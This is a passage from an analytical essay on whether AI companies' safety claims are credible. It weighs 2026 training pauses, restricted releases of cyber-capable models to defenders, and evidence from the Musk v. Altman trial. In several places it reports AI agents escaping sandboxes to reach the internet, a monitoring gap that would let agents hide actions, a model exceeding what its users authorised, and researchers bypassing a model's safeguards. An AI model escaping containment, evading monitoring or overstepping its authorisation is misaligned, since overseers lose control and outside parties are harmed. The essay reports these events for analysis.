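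Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress, which would protect a leading company's position. He also called for companies to take enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, which would delay the most capable models first. Karpf's objection is therefore a fair reason to give the essay little weight as evidence, though it doesn't show that Amodei wrote it for commercial reasons. The endorsements are weak evidence for the same reason, since a leading company could endorse the proposal hoping to keep its lead, and a company further back could endorse it hoping to catch up.

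A leading developer could make its safety claims more credible by proposing a limit and being the first to accept it. In November, in Part 2 of the essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build their own successors. This comes closer to a sacrifice, because Amodei had written in September that self-improvement was starting to happen at Anthropic too, so such a limit could slow its own work. He also wrote that the company had taken first steps towards following his framework voluntarily. The strength of this evidence depends on where the limits are set, and a limit on "full" self-improvement might not restrict any developer for some time.

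### A delay at Meta, and a second pause at OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). A delayed launch does put a company at some disadvantage, but companies also delay products that aren't ready, and security faults are an ordinary reason for doing so. Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, since it supported his argument that companies could manage without a general slowdown. An observer can learn almost nothing from the delay without some record of what Meta's testers found and what the launch date had been.

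OpenAI's second pause followed within days. In September, less than a month after the large training run had restarted, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. This pause was broader than the August halt, which had covered only some training, and it suggests that the August repairs were insufficient. A company sincerely concerned about safety could make that mistake as easily as one driven by competition, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's motives either way.

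OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the faults before resuming training. It gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

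The pause was evidently for more than publicity, since the tests found real faults. But a company that cared only about its business would also have wanted to find them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them could have sued or stopped being a customer. A pause that continued after the repairs, while researchers worked out why the models kept looking for ways out, would have pointed to a safety motive. OpenAI resumed training once it had made the repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

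Outsiders can't say whether those repairs were enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

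OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by competition alone. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but dropped the plan after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, late September). It gave up a finished or nearly finished product in a close race. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, so no victim or regulator had yet forced it to act on this model.

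Even so, an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI could expect little sympathy for selling one after the summer's attacks. It also had Astra to offer in the meantime, so it would have kept some of the customers who wanted the newer model. A competitive developer might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too, though it would have been more tempted to release the model with extra monitoring and fix the fault later. The evidence that OpenAI acted for safety will grow stronger the longer it withholds the model, especially if a rival releases something comparable.

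### What the cases add up to

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The company's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 may be the best-known example. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choice in ways that are not obvious.

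That last possibility is the main difficulty with the cases of 2026. Most of the pauses came after a developer's own models had attacked someone or escaped, when stopping was prudent for almost any company. The cases also aren't independent. Several stem from the attack on Hugging Face, so they shouldn't each count as separate evidence of good intentions. The ratings in the table are rough judgements of motive only.

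| Case | What the developer gave up | What else could explain it | How well it separates the motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Nothing yet | Both motives favour such a clause | Hardly at all |
| Anthropic's policy 3.0, February 2026 | Some credibility, but no sales | A sincere belief that pausing alone would backfire | Weakly, towards competition |
| OpenAI's August halt | Two weeks of some training, and its largest run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, legal risk, a coming share sale | Weakly, towards safety |
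| Anthropic's halt, July to August | Some cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models | Hardly at all |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" and its endorsements, September | Little, apart from promises to admit evaluators | A slowdown can protect a lead or help a rival catch up | Hardly at all |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | An earlier launch | An unfinished or insecure product | Hardly at all |
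| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A second escape, and possible claims from affected organisations | Weakly, towards safety |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | An unreliable product, and legal risk after the earlier attacks | Moderately, towards safety |

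## Does giving defenders first access make cyber capability work defensive?

A developer can give a model to some people before others, instead of launching it to everyone or shelving it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with models unusually good at finding software flaws, and both said defenders should have them first. If outsiders can recognise safety-motivated capability research anywhere, it should be in cybersecurity, because developers there describe the capability itself as protective.

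### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner never intended, such as reveal stored passwords. To repair the flaw, a programmer has to know where it is and what triggers it, and an attacker needs the same knowledge to exploit it. A model that reads a program and reports its flaws therefore helps both in the same way.

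Once a flaw is found, the programmer has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. But maintainers can search a program for flaws before they release it, and one fix can protect every user. Who benefits depends largely on who searches first and how quickly the fixes follow.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared AI models with fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software until it crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers. Fuzzers did help them, but defenders now rely on fuzzers too. Carlini and colleagues, who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, expect AI to favour defenders in the long run as well, but attackers might gain at first if developers release models carelessly,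 which is the argument for giving defenders a head start.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for sharing it with defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

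Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some partners had also fixed flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

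On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wrote that general release would need safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop". A week later it put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale, ending a 63-day restriction on models of that class.

Their cyber abilities remained restricted, however. Anthropic said separate AI systems would detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could use the same underlying model without those limits, under the name Mythos 5.

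This arrangement lasted three days before a US government ban on access by foreign nationals forced Anthropic to disable both models for all customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic said the flaws this exposed were minor and already known. By 1 July the government had lifted the controls and cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, but Anthropic still had to arrange access for its wider group of partners (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). A developer's plan to give defenders first access can therefore depend on which defenders a government trusts.

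### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI launched its own programme for defenders, Daybreak, in May. Daybreak removes many of the filters that stop OpenAI's commercial models from answering cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access added in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

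Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) appeared only days after OpenAI had delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios reported that many defenders were finding that frontier models refused their requests, so safeguards against attackers can also hinder repairs.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Both companies thus sold a general model while reserving its most dangerous capabilities for people they had approved.

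### Three claims about defence

Giving defenders first access to a cyber capability can support three claims: that the developer sought the capability for defence, that it arose as a by-product of general training, and that the developer arranged its release to favour defence. The first two conflict if they are about the same skill, but the third can be true alongside either.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for cyber skills, and that these emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, cyber defence can't have been the reason for training the model, so it doesn't make the training safety-motivated. Anthropic may have had other safety reasons for the training.

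Mythos Preview also led on a range of ordinary coding tests, which gives some support to the by-product claim. But its cyber gains were very large. In one test, the previous model, Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) offers a different explanation, which it calls highly speculative. It suggests that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on cyber tasks. Success in these tasks is easy to check, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic could also have turned tests from its safety audits into training exercises. If it did, safety testing contributed to the capability it was meant to watch for. The post draws on no inside information, while Anthropic's staff know how they trained the model but have an interest in how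 it looks. Testing the model before and after each stage of training would show where the skill arose, but outsiders would need access to those versions.

OpenAI has a better case that it sought a capability for defence. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber for security work, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, and gave it only to approved users. CyberScoop reported that the model completed 95 percent of the sensitive requests in OpenAI's own test, compared with 1.5 percent for the general model it was built on. OpenAI designed the new model to refuse less, so the gap probably doesn't reflect skill alone. The defensive work also has a commercial purpose. OpenAI signed up 16 large security companies as partners that can build its models into their own products, and a developer with no interest in safety would want those customers too.

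There is more public evidence for the claim about release. Both companies chose who got access and publicly kept the general version more restricted. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* finds hype in Anthropic's warnings, but even it considers Glasswing the correct response. But this evidence concerns what developers did with a capability they already had. A company could train a model purely to beat its rivals, discover that it was dangerous, and then release it carefully.

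### What the restriction cost and what it earned

Anthropic kept its strongest model from most customers for nine weeks, giving up sales while partners began repairs. Its safeguards on Fable 5 continued to put it at some commercial disadvantage, because they also blocked harmless requests and required the company to keep business customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic acknowledged that the data rule had "real costs" with customers.

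The lost sales may have been smaller than they appear. Mythos Preview cost participants two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5 later did, which suggests it was expensive to run. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks until the company had enough capacity. If chips were already scarce in April, Anthropic could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos Preview.

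A restricted release is also good advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute did find a difference in a related skill, carrying out attacks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Schneier also complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing the details. That complaint is harder to answer, though publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

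Glasswing's partners may also become paying customers, but so far they aren't tied to Anthropic alone. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* listed Cisco and Cloudflare among the companies that could build on OpenAI's models, and both had already used Mythos Preview.

The project also supports Anthropic's claim to a special role. When announcing it, the company argued that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". A developer that feared attacks by hostile states could believe this, but the same argument is also a case for more investment in American AI companies and fewer limits on them.

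### Evidence that would separate the two readings

**Repair rates.** A head start protects people only if the flaws found are then repaired. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the first public totals for open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the programs' maintainers, who had patched 97, or about 6 percent. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 percent. The share patched had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

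These totals are rough. Many reports had no independent check and may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it removed duplicates from the November total, which would by itself raise the percentage patched. About five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, could find only 202 in the company's detailed ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent.

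The main obstacle to fixing flaws is human labour. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Companies fixing their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a product based on a generally available Anthropic model. A developer that cared mainly about defence would therefore spend more on repairs, even though finding large numbers of new flaws attracts more publicity. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support towards repairs. A shrinking backlog of unpatched flaws would be good evidence that it had done so.

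The 63-day head start was shorter than the 90 days software companies conventionally allow between discovering a flaw and publishing it. This matters less if Fable 5's safeguards work, because attackers then still lack the model's best cyber skills. If the safeguards fail, the head start ended in June. Rivals with comparable models could also end it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, noted that some people already considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. They also pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe.

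Anthropic tied the general release to its safeguards rather than to the progress of repairs. Yet only a week before the launch, it had said that the necessary safeguards did not exist. It must have had some version of them by then, because by its own account testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Perhaps it meant safeguards precise enough to let harmless cyber requests through, which Fable 5's are not. A developer could avoid such doubts by publishing its release conditions in advance. Otherwise, an observer can't easily tell whether it released a model because the model was ready or because a rival was close.

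**Defenders who cannot pay.** Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by then it had admitted about 200 organisations. Its $100 million in credits could help some of them use the model. Cash for maintainers addresses the shortage of labour more directly, but the initial donations came to $4 million. OpenAI later committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. That is much larger, but a six-month subsidy could also be an introductory offer. Renewing it for users who are unlikely to become profitable customers would be better evidence of a defensive purpose.

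Google, which develops competing models, was among Glasswing's launch partners. A developer concerned only with its lead might have kept Mythos Preview away from Google, although Google's cloud service also sells access to Anthropic's models. If a request to Fable 5 looks like an attempt to copy its abilities into another model, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. This restriction protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Sharing the cyber safeguards with competitors would reveal more about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but in October it was still deciding who qualified through its own expanded access programme. Giving that decision to an outside body would reduce Anthropic's influence over both customers and competitors.

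## How much weight do developers' own accounts deserve?

Most of what outsiders know about why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, or why OpenAI built Daybreak, comes from the companies themselves. Any company can give a good account of its own reasons, but some accounts are harder to shape than others, depending largely on who the speaker expects to read or hear them.

| Kind of account | Audience | What discourages a false account |
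|---|---|---|
| Public mission statement | Everyone | Very little, since the wording is usually too broad to be false |
| Statement to investors or recruits | People deciding whether to pay or join | They may leave, complain or sue |
| Sworn testimony | A court | Perjury charges, hostile questions and documents that contradict it |
| Private note written at the time | The writer | The writer has nobody to persuade |

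An observer can usually learn more from each kind than from the one above it. A competitive developer would publish a noble mission about as often as a safety-motivated one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Its founder would be much less likely to have privately filled a journal with worries about dangerous AI.

The order has exceptions. A prospectus that investors can sue over may be more reliable than an executive's sworn testimony about how he felt nine years earlier. Lying under oath is a crime, but it is very hard to prove when the lie is about the witness's own motives.

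The lawsuit Musk v. Altman produced accounts of all four kinds from the same small group of people. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, "stole a charity" by using his support for a nonprofit and then turning the nonprofit into a business that made them rich. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026.

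### What the founders told different audiences

In its 2015 founding certificate, OpenAI gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and said it would seek to make the technology open source for the public benefit "when applicable". In 2020 it changed the purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and replaced the open-source commitment with a promise to "distribute" the technology. OpenAI (2025) quoted both versions when it asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Neither passage mentions safety, and OpenAI could hardly break the 2015 promise because it decides for itself when openness is "applicable".

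The founders were more specific when they wanted money. OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its donors had committed $1 billion, but according to its tax filings it received about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. The announcement may have been true when OpenAI made it, since donors don't always pay what they commit. An email asking for donations also mentioned $100,000 from Brockman and $10 million from Altman. Brockman admitted under oath before the trial that he never gave the money and said he did not believe Altman had either, according to *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. A donor who received the email could not easily have found this out.

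Brockman also testified that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation for his work at OpenAI, and that "it definitely mattered". In August 2017 he had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" Local News Matters reported that he told the court this was the sum that would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He agreed that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it.

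Altman's testimony was more flattering to OpenAI. He said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Brockman's admission deserves more weight because it was against his own interest, and people seldom invent statements that harm them. But Musk's lawyers already had Brockman's journal, so he could not easily have denied that he had thought about getting rich.

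### Brockman's journal

By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money to build AGI. They discussed forming a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose, but the talks with Musk broke down in September. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his notes that he and Sutskever had concluded "we truly want the b-corp". That day he also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

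Brockman wrote that a commitment to the nonprofit would prove to be a lie if the founders soon formed a B-corp, not that he had already lied. Yet The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman had called his public commitment to the nonprofit mission "a lie". It also reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had written that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) reproduces her actual words, which were that the entries "could be read to suggest" it. Her order quoted the conditional sentence in full, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), but her own paraphrase elsewhere in the order left out the condition.

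Even with the condition, the sentence may mean that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, or that he had already decided on the change and was working out what he could safely say. Other lines are harder to read innocently. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and he expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. By writing "correctly", Brockman conceded in private that Musk would have a point, which is awkward for OpenAI. He also wrote that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

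OpenAI replied in January with longer extracts and a commentary, *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It said that Brockman was writing about a demand from Musk, who wanted him and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving Musk two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for some time and signing a non-solicitation agreement. According to OpenAI, they thought it would be deceptive to accept these terms and later form a for-profit company without Musk's approval, so they never accepted. "No one ever lied to Elon", OpenAI wrote. It added that the founders kept Musk on the board and tried to raise money for the nonprofit, and that he resigned in February 2018.

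OpenAI's explanation fits the sentence about the lie quite well, but it does not rebut the judge's other evidence. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, had told Musk by email that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. The judge also cited later assurances from Altman and Brockman. She was deciding only whether the evidence could support the fraud claim, and so whether it should go to a jury. She did not find that Brockman had deceived anyone.

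### Why private notes are still hard to read

Safety does appear in the private records. According to notes of a September 2017 call with Musk, Sutskever described one version of the mission as "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". He had less reason to try to impress people on a private call than in a press release, although Musk supplied most of OpenAI's cash. Musk said on the same call that they had to tell the story of the new structure well and "not lose moral high ground".

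In the November notes that OpenAI published, Brockman wrote mostly about money, control and Musk. This is weaker evidence of a competitive motive than it looks, because the founders were deciding on a corporate structure that day, and even founders who thought about little except safety would have written about money and control.

In the notes, Brockman ranked a B-corp with suitable control first among the founders' options, followed by a nonprofit with plenty of funding, then quitting to do "our own thing". People who wanted only to get rich would probably not have put a well-funded nonprofit ahead of a company of their own. So the founders seem to have wanted money for the work as well as for themselves. But the ranking does not show whether they wanted to build AGI for safety, for fame, out of scientific curiosity or to beat Google.

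OpenAI says that it needed a for-profit company to raise enough capital. Brockman's notes partly support this, since they record doubts about whether a nonprofit could raise billions. But in the same notes he put the need for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", so the shortage he worried about was still some way off. A for-profit company would pay for the mission later and could make its founders very rich, so he had both reasons to want one. An observer could separate the two motives only by knowing whether Brockman would have wanted a B-corp that gave him no shares, and he may not have known that himself.

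Developers can deceive themselves about their own motives. A founder who stands to gain a fortune from a plan has a strong incentive to find the case for it convincing, and he will then sincerely write down the noble reason. A private note can show that its writer wasn't consciously lying about his reasons, but not which of them led him to act.

Readers also see only what becomes public through a lawsuit. Musk's lawyers chose the most damaging lines from the journal. OpenAI responded with longer passages, but it selected those too, and it marked an omission in the middle of the November notes. Large parts of the story of 2017 are blacked out in the public copy of OpenAI's 2025 request to the judge. The full journal might make Brockman look better or worse.

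The trial may also have made such evidence scarcer. Any executive who followed it now knows that a hostile lawyer may read a private journal aloud in court. Some will stop keeping one, and others will write more guardedly. Notes from 2017 are therefore probably more candid than notes from 2027 will be.

### Musk's own reasons

Musk told the jury that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI, his own AI company, is for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AGI was dangerous, but suggested that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge. The judge had let OpenAI raise xAI at the trial because Musk's credibility and "potential financial incentives are directly at issue"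 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026).

According to OpenAI, Musk demanded full control and a majority of the shares in 2017. He said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. He later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Much of this is the recollection of people he was suing. The notes of the September call are better evidence, and in them Musk says he has to work out how to move from a nonprofit to a B-corp or something similar. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that nobody building AGI should seek a profit, unless he made an exception for a company he would run.

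Musk's emails from the same month could have come from a donor who felt betrayed or from a man who had just failed to get control. After Sutskever set out what would be needed to stop Musk from controlling AGI, Musk replied that the others should either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop paying until they made a firm commitment to stay, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was funding their startup for nothing (PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*).

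Musk asked for more than $100 billion in damages and wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. His willingness to forgo the money is weak evidence of selfless motives because, as a rival of OpenAI, he would gain from a ruling that threw the company into disorder shortly before its share sale, whoever received the money.

### What the court decided

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)).

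The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. They did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, as the law academics Murray and Andhov pointed out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). The jury made no finding on anyone's motive, so the verdict supports neither Savitt's claim afterward that the jury had quickly seen the lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance nor Musk's written claim that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity.

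Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. A separate appeal in that court, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres, made news in July. OpenAI has since written that "the court has affirmed" the verdict against Musk, but it does not name an appeal ruling. The phrase may refer to the trial judge's decision to adopt the verdict.

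A decision in Musk's favour would also not have settled whether OpenAI built powerful AI for the sake of safety. The judge said "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail (The Information). She let Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, describe AI's risks in general terms and the incentives of the companies building it. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, in part because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Russell told the jury that "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". He agreed that the same financial incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

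### What Anthropic led people to expect

The dispute about Anthropic's early assurances concerns the second kind of account in the table, what a company tells investors and recruits. Critics on AI safety forums say Anthropic led early backers, many of them effective altruists, and some early staff to expect that it would not push the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most of the common benchmarks. Critics saw this as breaking an assurance, while Anthropic's defenders saw it as consistent with a plan to stay at the frontier.

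Both sides could be reporting the same conversations honestly. Suppose an Anthropic executive told an investor in 2021 that the company did not intend to push the frontier. The investor might have taken this to mean that Anthropic would never have the best model, a promise it broke by releasing Claude 3. The executive might have meant only that Anthropic would not release anything far beyond what the public could already use. Anthropic arguably kept that promise, since Claude 3 came out almost a year after GPT-4 and wasn't far ahead of it. Or the executive might have meant that Anthropic would avoid speeding up the race, and nobody can check whether it did.

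An assurance this vague is useful to a company, even if nobody made it vague on purpose, because recruits who fear AI take it as a promise of restraint and investors who want returns take it as a sign that the company is a serious competitor. Critics are right that a careful company should have noticed and corrected the misunderstanding, especially if the misunderstanding helped it hire.

Statements made before March 2024 are the most useful here because the dispute over Claude 3 can't have influenced them. "Core views" describes Anthropic's secrecy about its capability research, which fits a policy of restraint, but it contains no promise to stay behind competitors. In 2023, a LessWrong reader reported that one employee had described a plan to stay near the front without leading. This account is second-hand, but it shows that critics did not invent the expectation after the dispute began.

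Recollections given after the release need more care. If an investor who still owns shares says that Anthropic promised him restraint, his account deserves extra weight because it goes against his interest. An investor or employee who remembers no such promise may well be right, but owning shares gives them a reason to remember it that way. Critics who already wanted the company to stop also have an interest, because a broken promise helps their case.

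On this evidence, some people had good reason to expect more restraint from Anthropic than they got. The evidence that Anthropic set out to mislead them is much weaker. Anthropic could have meant what it said in 2021 and changed its mind when the competition grew, so even proof of a broken promise would be more useful for judging how far to rely on the company's next assurance than for judging why it trains frontier models.

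### Changes of mind and former colleagues

Companies sometimes change their statements because they have learned something, so the direction of the changes is a better test of sincerity than consistency alone. OpenAI first said its technology would be open source, then said it would "distribute" it, and its 2026 principles omit its earlier pledge to help a rival that is close to AGI. Anthropic held back its first chatbot but went on to compete for the lead, and it later dropped its pledge to pause. All four changes gave the companies more commercial freedom. If a developer were changing its position only in response to evidence about safety, some of the changes should also go against its commercial interests. Anthropic's call for limits on self-improving AI might become an example if the limits also bind Anthropic.

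People who have left a company can say what its current staff won't. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Sutskever, from OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and from Toner, the former board member who helped write CSET's study of costly signals. Their inside knowledge makes their testimony valuable, but Sutskever and Toner had been on the board that removed Altman in 2023, and Sutskever and Murati later founded their own AI companies. The testimony was also mainly about whether people could trust Altman. A dishonest executive might still want AI to be safe, but observers should give his account of his own motives very little weight.

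The judge had to decide which of the former insiders' statements the jury could hear, and her approach is a sensible guide for anyone weighing such statements. She excluded a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 social media posts about why he left, because they were hearsay. She also excluded testimony that only quoted a newspaper article about Altman's removal. But she allowed questions to Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former board member, about an article on AI regulation that they had written themselves. A witness can explain and defend her own words under questioning. Outside a courtroom, the executive's posts still deserve some weight, particularly if he gave up money or standing by publishing them, but they deserve less until someone has been able to question him.

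### A standard to hold them to

A developer's account of its motives can be useful even if nobody can tell whether it is sincere. Once a company has said that it builds frontier models for the sake of safety, its staff can ask why a release went ahead before the tests were finished, and investors can't say they weren't warned about delays. This may make the statement hard to abandon, even for a company that made it purely for show.

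How well this works depends on the wording and on who can enforce it. Musk had money, lawyers and a judge willing to let a donor sue over a charity's promises, and he still lost because he waited too long. Most employees and small donors could not have got as far as a trial. They would be better protected if a developer kept a dated record of what it tells investors and recruits about the frontier, and specified which kind of release would break that commitment. If Anthropic had done this in 2021, people could have checked Claude 3 against the text instead of relying on their memories of what was said.

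## Why do realists distrust defensive justifications between states?

Realists explain world politics mainly by the pursuit of power and security under anarchy, which scholars of international relations define as the absence of a common ruler over states. They think anarchy makes defensive justifications very hard to believe. When a government doubts its neighbour's account of its motives, no authority above the two states can question witnesses, order the release of documents or enforce a promise. A state planning an attack would call its weapons defensive, just as a state that only feared one would. Even if a government is sincere, a later one may have different plans.

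Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, coined the term "security dilemma". Groups that live side by side with no higher authority have to worry about attack and domination, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst in turn. Herz argues that this competition can begin even when no group wants to conquer another, and that it continues because no group ever feels entirely safe.

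The best-known analysis is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which observes that many measures states take for their own safety make other states less safe, unlike bars on a householder's windows, which alarm only burglars. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that only Germany could use a superior fleet for conquest, because it would let the German army invade Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considered this half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often forgot that they could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

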